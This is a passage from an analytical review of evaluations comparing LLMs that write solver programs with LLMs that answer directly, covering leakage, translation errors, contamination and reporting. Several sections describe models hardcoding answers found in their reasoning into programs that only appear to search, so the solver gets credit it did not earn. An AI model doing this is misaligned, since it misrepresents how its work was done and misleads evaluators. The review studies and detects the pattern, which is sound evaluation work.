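The paper's abstract and text disagree about the main result. The abstract reports that formalizing did worse than direct answering in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The text gives 12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others, or 16 of 24 in total. The text uses "15 out of 24" for the number of combinations in which Python beat Z3, so that figure may have been put in the abstract by mistake. Direct answering wins most of the comparisons on either count. The more interesting result is that it won three-quarters of the comparisons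 for reasoning models but only half for the rest. The weakest model, Qwen2.5, did better as a formalizer.

The formalizers lost to direct answering even though they had up to five chances to revise a program that crashed or found no plan, and direct answering had none. Since the calendar problems state that a solution exists, the model could also infer from "no plan found" that its program must be wrong. Revision fixed most of the crashes and many of the programs that found no plan, but not the wrong plans.

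Any hardcoded answers would also have helped formalizers score points by answering directly. One program by o3-mini plans a 16-day trip with seven days in Bucharest, seven in Lyon and four in Porto. It first stores the lengths of the stays in variables, as a real search would. In the comments, the model then works out that the flights must be on days 7 and 13. The program sets those two days and prints the finished itinerary without using the stored lengths to calculate it.

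Amonkar and colleagues also found that formalizers lost more accuracy on large problems than theory predicts. If a problem has *n* unknowns with *d* possible values each, its description grows roughly with *n* + *d*, while the number of combinations to search can reach *dⁿ*. Ten unknowns with ten values each need only a short description but allow ten billion combinations. Because a formalizer writes only the description, its accuracy should fall much less as problems grow than if it also had to search the combinations. Yet in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, Python formalizers were less than half as accurate on the problems with the most constraints as on those with the fewest.

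Translation errors could produce this drop even if the solver never struggled. Suppose a model translates each constraint correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. It gets all ten constraints of a small problem right 82% of the time, but all 40 constraints of a large one only 45% of the time. This fits the researchers' hand-checked errors, most of which were wrongly stated constraints. (Their introduction and conclusion blame missing constraints, but their own count found those to be much less common.)

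One study proposed that the models did poorly because they solved the problem in their reasoning traces instead of leaving it to the solver. It sorted 160 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 by whether the model was mainly designing code, solving the problem itself or hardcoding an answer. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces and fewer than three-quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about code. Passages of solving also used more than 1.5 times as many tokens as passages about code. This shows that the models were doing the solver's job, but not that doing so lowered their accuracy. A larger 2026 study by Amonkar and colleagues found no link between the amount of solving and accuracy, so wrongly stated constraints are the better explanation.

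In their preliminary tests, giving models five worked examples instead of one improved some direct answers on Meeting Planning. When the researchers inspected the errors made with one example, they found that many were answers in the wrong format, which the extra examples had fixed. Without this check, they might have concluded that examples teach models to plan. They then relaxed the format requirements and used a language model to tidy the outputs.

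### Right answers with weaker working

A gain in accuracy can also be real without being a gain in reasoning. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models on competition math with and without a Python interpreter. They chose problems where code helps but a full solution also needs an argument. For example, a model asked for the smallest value of an expression may use Python to try many numbers, then report the smallest result without showing that nothing smaller is possible. The researchers call this "tool-induced myopia".

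Access to Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. The comparison of reasoning covered only solutions with correct final answers. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without Python, and judged the one written without Python to have fewer errors 52.4% of the time. Solutions written with Python also skipped 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, against 46.2% for those written without it.

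Their abstract pairs an accuracy gain of up to 19.3 points with a finding that solutions without tools win up to 41.5% more often. These two figures come from different models:

| Model | Accuracy without Python | Accuracy with Python | Judge prefers the solution with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
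| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |

The 19.3-point gain was o4-mini's, and the judge slightly preferred its solutions with Python. The 41.5% figure corresponds to GPT-4.1-mini, which became less accurate with Python. The judge favored the Python solutions of only two models, the two whose accuracy rose most, so these results don't support the idea that large gains in accuracy come with worse reasoning.

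A milder claim has better evidence. All seven models skipped more of the reference steps when they had Python, and an automatic step checker gave six of them lower marks. Logical errors and unsupported assumptions became more common in nearly all models, while arithmetic errors became rarer. But a model may skip a reference step simply because it found another valid route. And if Python let a model solve harder problems, its correct solutions would include more difficult ones, which could lower its marks for reasoning even if it reasoned as well as it did without Python.

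Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions by hand and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. They chose the solutions that looked worst on their other measures, so the percentage is a check on those measures, not an estimate of how common the problem is.

Tool-induced myopia is close to the reverse of translation leakage, in which the model finds the answer but the program gets the credit. With tool-induced myopia, the program finds the answer, and a reader who sees only the score may credit the model with an argument it never made.

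### Inflated scores and misplaced credit

Suppose a formalizer scores 80% on a set of seating puzzles and direct answering scores 70%. If the scorer missed ten points' worth of right answers from direct answering, the formalizer's lead is inflated and there is no gain to explain. If the scorer read everything correctly, the gain is real, but the solver may not have produced it. For example, the formalizer's prompt might have led the model to reason for longer in its trace and then write code that just prints the answer it found. Better scoring fixes an inflated lead but not credit wrongly given to the solver, because the answers counted in that case are already right.

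Leakage mainly leads to misplaced credit. It can't by itself make a formalizer more accurate than direct answering, because a hardcoded program is only as accurate as the answer it copies from the trace. If every program were hardcoded, the formalizer would need some other advantage to score higher, such as a longer trace or a tidier output.

Leakage can, however, hide a weak formalizer. Suppose a model can write a correct search for only half of the puzzles but can solve 70% of them in its trace. By hardcoding the puzzles it can't formalize, it could match or even beat direct answering, and nobody could tell from the scores that half of its searches fail. In the 2026 study by Amonkar and colleagues, the closest case is GPT-OSS-120B on Meeting Planning, where 40 of its 100 Python programs were hardcoded. Across the study, only 9% of the programs that ran inherited anything from the trace,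 and hiding the problem's values from the models removed nearly all of the solving without lowering accuracy. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain much of the score for most formalizers in that study.

Even when a gain is large and shows no sign of leakage, its cause can be hard to identify. *MathConstraint* (2026) reports results for newer models on 329 combinatorial problems, with and without access to Python. With Python, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 18.5% to 70.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 51.7% to 72.9%, and GPT-5.5's from 66.9% to 80.9%. *MathConstraint* interprets the results with Python as measuring an additional skill, turning informal constraints into a search that a computer can run.

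That interpretation is reasonable, but the paper also reports that Python and longer reasoning can partly replace each other. Without tools, Sonnet reasoned less than other models and tended to commit to invalid solutions. Its 52-point gain therefore partly reflects how little it reasoned in the baseline. The gain is a good reason for Sonnet users to turn Python on, but a researcher who wants to know what the solver contributes would also have to test Sonnet without Python when it reasons for longer.

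## Tests that separate reasoning from translation artefacts

If a formalizer's score depends on answers worked out in the trace, the score should fall when the model can no longer work them out there. Amonkar and colleagues tested this in their 2026 study of solver-like behavior by warning the models in the prompt, giving them several problems at once, or hiding the problem's values. Each time, they compared the new program with the one the same model wrote for the same problem under the ordinary prompt.

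| Intervention | Pairs compared | Solving tokens per problem | Accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about hardcoded answers | 2,000 | −23% | +1 (−1 to +2) |
| Warning about any solving | 2,000 | −15% | 0 (−2 to +1) |
| Five problems per prompt | 1,400 | −62% | −5.9 (−11.0 to −0.5) |
| Hidden values | 800 | −97% | +2.6 (−0.5 to +5.9) |

The study tested the warnings on every model and dataset. It tested the other two interventions only on Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and tested hidden values on only two of the four datasets.

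### Warnings and batches

One warning to the model was not to work out the answer and then write code that only outputs it. The other was not to do any arithmetic with the given values before writing code. Both used word problems about hourly pay as examples, so they revealed nothing about scheduling or logic puzzles.

With either warning, solving fell from 20% of the average trace to between 14% and 15%, and most traces still contained some. The warnings reduced hardcoding much more. On Meeting Planning, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 hardcoded Python programs without a warning, none with the first warning and one with the second. But with the first warning, its partly fixed programs on that task, which followed an order of visits chosen in the trace, rose from 11 to 15. An evaluator who looked only for printed answers would have missed this increase.

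Batching five similar problems should let a model design its encoding once while still having to solve each problem separately. In practice, the models cut their total reasoning by 61% and their solving by almost exactly the same proportion, so solving took up nearly the same share as before. Accuracy fell most on the ZebraLogic logic grids, by 15 to 26 points for each model in each language. Batching is therefore a poor test of leakage, since a lower score could come from less solving or less careful translation.

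### Hiding the values

The third intervention replaces a problem's values with placeholders, and the program receives the real values only when it runs. The seating puzzle could look like this:

> Person1, Person2 and Person3 sit in chairs 1 to 3, counted from the left. Person1 is left of Person2. Person3 is not in chair N1, and Person2 is not in chair N2. N1 and N2 are different numbers.

The model has to write its program without knowing N1 or N2:

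```
from itertools import permutations
for p1, p2, p3 in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if p1 < p2 and p3 != VALUES["N1"] and p2 != VALUES["N2"]:
        print(VALUES["Person1"], p1,
              VALUES["Person2"], p2,
              VALUES["Person3"], p3)
```

Before running the program, the test software adds a line at the top:

```
VALUES = {"Person1": "Ann", "Person2": "Bob", "Person3": "Cy",
          "N1": 1, "N2": 2}
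```

The program then prints the familiar seating, with Ann in chair 1, Bob in chair 3 and Cy in chair 2. If N2 were 3, the right answer would be Ann in chair 1, Bob in chair 2 and Cy in chair 3. The model reads the same text in both cases, so no answer it writes in advance can be right for both.

A model could still solve part of the seating problem. Whatever the two numbers are, at least one valid seating has Person1 in chair 1, and a clever model could deduce that and hard-code it in the program. A meeting problem with many unknown clock times leaves much less to deduce. Amonkar and colleagues also shuffled the placeholder numbers, so a time called T1 need not come before T2.

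With placeholders, solving fell from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78, and the share of traces with any solving fell from 94% to 15%. Even the lower figures are probably too high, because a human who read ten of the paragraphs that the judge had labeled as solving agreed with only four of the labels.

Accuracy did not fall. The interval makes a loss of more than about half a point unlikely, so leakage was not raising the score on these tasks. It seems to have lowered the score for GPT-OSS-120B's Python programs on Meeting Planning, where accuracy rose from 66% to 82% with placeholders. Placeholders fixed 28 problems, and in 13 of them the original program had inherited something from the trace. Another 12 problems went from right to wrong, leaving a net gain of 16. Each problem had one attempt per condition, so some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, but inherited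 answers are the most likely reason that the gains outnumbered the losses.

When the values were hidden, Qwen's reasoning grew by 54% overall and more than tripled on Calendar Scheduling. In the longest traces the researchers read, the extra text was about values the program might receive, such as a meeting that ends at 24:00. Davis warned of this burden in programs written without looking at the numbers. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, however, became 31% shorter.

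Placeholders work only where the values can be separated cleanly from the rest of the problem, and Amonkar and colleagues used them only for the calendar and meeting tasks. In a logic grid, the clues make up the problem, and every deduction still works after the people are renamed. A contract may have no values to hide, and hiding its wording would remove the text the model is supposed to translate.

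### Finding the answer in the trace

If values can't be hidden, an evaluator with access to the trace can look for where the answer first appears. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning that Travels* for models that answer directly. They cut each trace into ten roughly equal parts and recorded the first part in which the model stated the correct final answer. For AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, a script searched for the number. For multiple-choice questions and ZebraLogic, a language model did the search, and a manual check of 100 cases found no errors.

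The researchers then gave weaker models the trace up to a given point and made them answer at once. On AIME, 94.5% of the weaker models' first correct answers came when or after the trace stated the answer. When the weaker models could continue the reasoning themselves, 88% of first correct answers came before the trace stated it. So forcing a weaker model to answer at once is a fairly good way to detect when a trace has stated the answer to a hard math problem. It works badly on multiple-choice questions, which weaker models can often answer correctly without the trace. On ZebraLogic, the weaker models could often fill in the whole grid before the trace had stated every cell. The trace had stated 83% of the cells, on average, when they first got the whole grid right.

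The 2026 study of solver-like behavior did not measure where in a formalizer's trace the answer first appears. Its judge counted an answer as a trace answer even if the model was only predicting what its finished program would print. Recording the position would show which answers could have shaped the drafted code, because an answer that first appears after the draft can't have.

The method has several limitations. Dividing the text into ten parts locates the answer only roughly. A search for a number can match an intermediate result that happens to equal the answer. Cheng and colleagues searched only for correct answers, but an evaluator looking for leakage would need to search for whatever the program printed, right or wrong. The search would also miss an answer that the model reached but didn't write down. Finding the answer shows only that the model could have copied it.

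### Comparing two translations

An evaluator can detect a misread clue by having the same text translated twice and comparing the results. If one program for the seating puzzle contains `Cy != 1` and the other contains `Cy != 2`, at least one of them must be wrong, even though both run. Neither hidden values nor a search of the trace will detect this kind of error.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a system that checks written reasoning. The system translates the reasoning into Prolog twice, once directly and once after restating each step in stricter terms. Software then compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two versions. If they differ greatly, or if an apparent error disappears after a small rewrite that still fits the text, the system attributes the problem to the translation rather than the reasoning.

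There is little evidence that SymDiag attributes errors to the right source. On 240 hand-checked examples, the system as a whole scored 70.7 out of 100 at telling sound reasoning from unsound, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms (F1). In a separate analysis, three rounds of feedback reduced translation errors from 20.1% of cases to almost none, but Cui and colleagues describe these as syntax failures, which would have produced an error message anyway. Failures that were neither syntax errors nor crashes fell only from about 21% to about 18%.

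GPT-OSS-120B also wrote both translations, so a clue it misread the same way twice would pass. Kim and colleagues' both-directions test has the same weakness. Using models from different companies, as *HyperLogic* did, should help.

A simpler version compares only the outputs. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, had models calculate the tax owed in 100 invented cases under nine edited sections of the US tax code. When used as formalizers, the models translated both the law and the case into Prolog. In some conditions, the system gave an answer only if two separate attempts agreed. Each cell below shows right answers, wrong answers and cases left unanswered.

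| Method | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 76 / 24 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 |
| One translation | 53 / 13 / 34 | 75 / 15 / 10 |
| Two translations that agree | 31 / 5 / 64 | 65 / 9 / 26 |
| Two direct answers that agree | 73 / 9 / 18 | 41 / 17 / 42 |

For GPT-5, requiring two translations to agree removed eight wrong answers and 22 right ones. In the five wrong answers that remained, both translations led to the same wrong amount. Comparing two direct answers was a much better filter for GPT-5, but a worse one for o3. Agreement helps decide which answers to trust, but it doesn't prove that a translation is faithful.

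Asking a language model to judge the translation can be even less informative. On one dataset in *FOL-Proof* (2026), judges based on Mistral and Phi models accepted over 96% of the correct translations but rejected only 5% and 11% of the incorrect ones. Stricter checks, which translate the formulas back and compare, rejected nearly everything. They were barely more accurate than rejecting every translation, which would have been right 76.9% of the time.

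Mechanical checks can be more precise, but they find fewer faults. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a numerical check of Lean statements in the ProofNet dataset flagged 85 with no false alarms, while a broader check of meaning flagged 203 with 17 false alarms. The numerical check can show that a statement is false, but not whether the error came from the translation or the source. One false statement it caught was a faithful translation of a source that was wrong.

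### Memorized cases and changed rules in tax law

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) used the same tax cases in *Reasoners or Translators?* to study training-data contamination, which can make direct answering look better than it is. They tried to separate this effect from the quality of translation.

They began with a recognition quiz. The model saw four versions of a test case, identical except for a few synonyms, and had to pick the one that matched the published wording exactly or answer "none". To correct for models that favor certain letters, the researchers put the original in positions the model tended to avoid and adjusted for chance:

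```
contamination = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)
```

"Observed" is how often the model picked the original, and "expected" is how often it picked the same position when no original was present. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 about 67% and GPT-4o about 25%.

Recognizing a question doesn't prove that the model used a memorized answer. Newer models also tend to be both better reasoners and more exposed to published tests, so a correlation between recognition and accuracy is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore changed the numbers in the cases, in the tax rules, or in both, and recalculated the answers. They compared direct answering with a pipeline in which the model translated the case into Prolog and human-coded tax rules did the rest. These are the average scores of the twelve models they tested:

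| Questions | Method | Original | New cases | New rules | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this amount right? | Direct | 93% | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| Is this amount right? | Prolog | 94% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| How much tax is due? | Direct | 58% | 53% | 56% | 50% |
| How much tax is due? | Prolog | 83% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates the direct scores, and some of the details support this. On the yes-or-no questions in the top rows, Gemini 3 Pro's direct score fell from 99% to 75% when both cases and rules changed. GPT-4o recognized far fewer of the cases, and its score stayed at 80%.

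But the new yes-or-no questions may also have been harder. For the changed cases, the researchers wrote the false claims by moving the correct tax by only 1% to 5%, so a rough calculation was not enough to reject them. If the original false claims were further off, direct answers would get worse even without memorization, while Prolog, which calculates exactly, would be unaffected. On questions that ask for the tax itself, which don't have this problem, direct scores fell by about 9 points instead of 15. Contamination probably did inflate the direct scores, but the 9-point drop is the better guide to how much.

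The Prolog pipeline's stability under new rules is limited evidence of how well the model translates, because the model had the same case to translate as before and the researchers supplied the new rules already coded. New cases are a better test of translation. The average score held up well on these, though o4-mini fell from 85% to 68% on the questions about tax due.

The study did not grade programs for leakage, but its scores nearly rule out leakage as the main cause of GPT-4o's gain from using Prolog. GPT-4o calculated the tax correctly in only 10% of cases when answering directly and in 82% through Prolog, so copying its own direct answers could explain very little of the gain. GPT-5.1 scored 82% directly and 83% through Prolog, so its scores don't show whether it copied answers into its programs.

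Comparing the two tax studies also shows how much the human-coded rules contributed. GPT-5 scored 83% with those rules and 80% when it answered directly. When Jurayj and colleagues had it translate the law as well, it got only 53 cases right, compared with 76 when it answered directly. The result in favor of Prolog therefore applies to translating cases after people have already translated the law, which is the hardest part.

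### What an evaluation should report

None of these checks covers every fault, but evaluators could avoid much of the confusion by publishing a few more counts. Jurayj and colleagues already list right, wrong and unanswered cases separately, and the distinction matters in their setting. They estimated the cost of using each system to file taxes, with $270 for every unanswered case and penalties or overpayments for wrong ones. GPT-5's translations came out at $123 per case and its direct answers at $299, although direct answering got more cases right. (The estimate for direct answering is very uncertain, at plus or minus $288.)

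Comparing formalizing with direct answering requires more than those three counts. Suppose an evaluation of 100 questions reports 78 correct answers for a formalizer and 70 for direct answering. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** The formalizer had up to five attempts to write a program that ran, and fell back on direct answering if none did or if the output was unreadable. The evaluators used a flexible extractor to read the formalizer's outputs but a strict one for direct answering.

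The evaluators then score both methods again, with one attempt per question and the flexible extractor for both:

| What to report | Direct answering | Formalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question | 1 | 1 |
| Executable rate (programs that ran) | – | 82 of 100 |
| Extraction rate (outputs the extractor could read) | 97 of 100 | 80 of 82 |
| Coverage without fallback | 97% | 80% |
| Hardcoded programs among the readable ones | – | 15 of 80 |
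| Right answers without fallback | 77 | 64 |
| Right answers with fallback | – | 76 |

Comparing the two methods on their first attempts is easier than giving both the same number of retries, because a direct answer produces no error message to trigger a retry. Evaluators can report the effect of retries separately.

The eight-point lead disappears in stages:

| Comparison | Direct answering | Formalizer |
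|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 70 | 78 |
| Same extractor for both | 77 | 78 |
| One attempt for both | 77 | 76 |
| No fallback | 77 | 64 |
| Only the 65 questions with a readable program that was not hardcoded | 52 | 51 |

Most of the formalizer's lead over direct answering comes from seven correct direct answers that the strict extractor missed, and retries account for the rest. Without the fallback, the formalizer scores well below direct answering because the model often can't write a program that runs.

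The last row isolates the solver's contribution. Of the formalizer's 64 right answers without fallback, 13 came from hardcoded programs, which leaves 51 for the solver. Direct answering got 77 right, including 12 of the 20 questions that needed the fallback. Assuming it also got the same 13 hardcoded questions right, 52 remain. On the questions that depended on the solver, the formalizer was therefore no more accurate than the model alone.

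The conclusion could have been different if the solver had been right on 60 of those 65 questions. Without a fallback, the formalizer would still get fewer right than direct answering, 73 to 77. But the solver would have beaten direct answering by eight questions where the model gave it a real search to do, and the sensible next step would then be to improve the programs that don't run.
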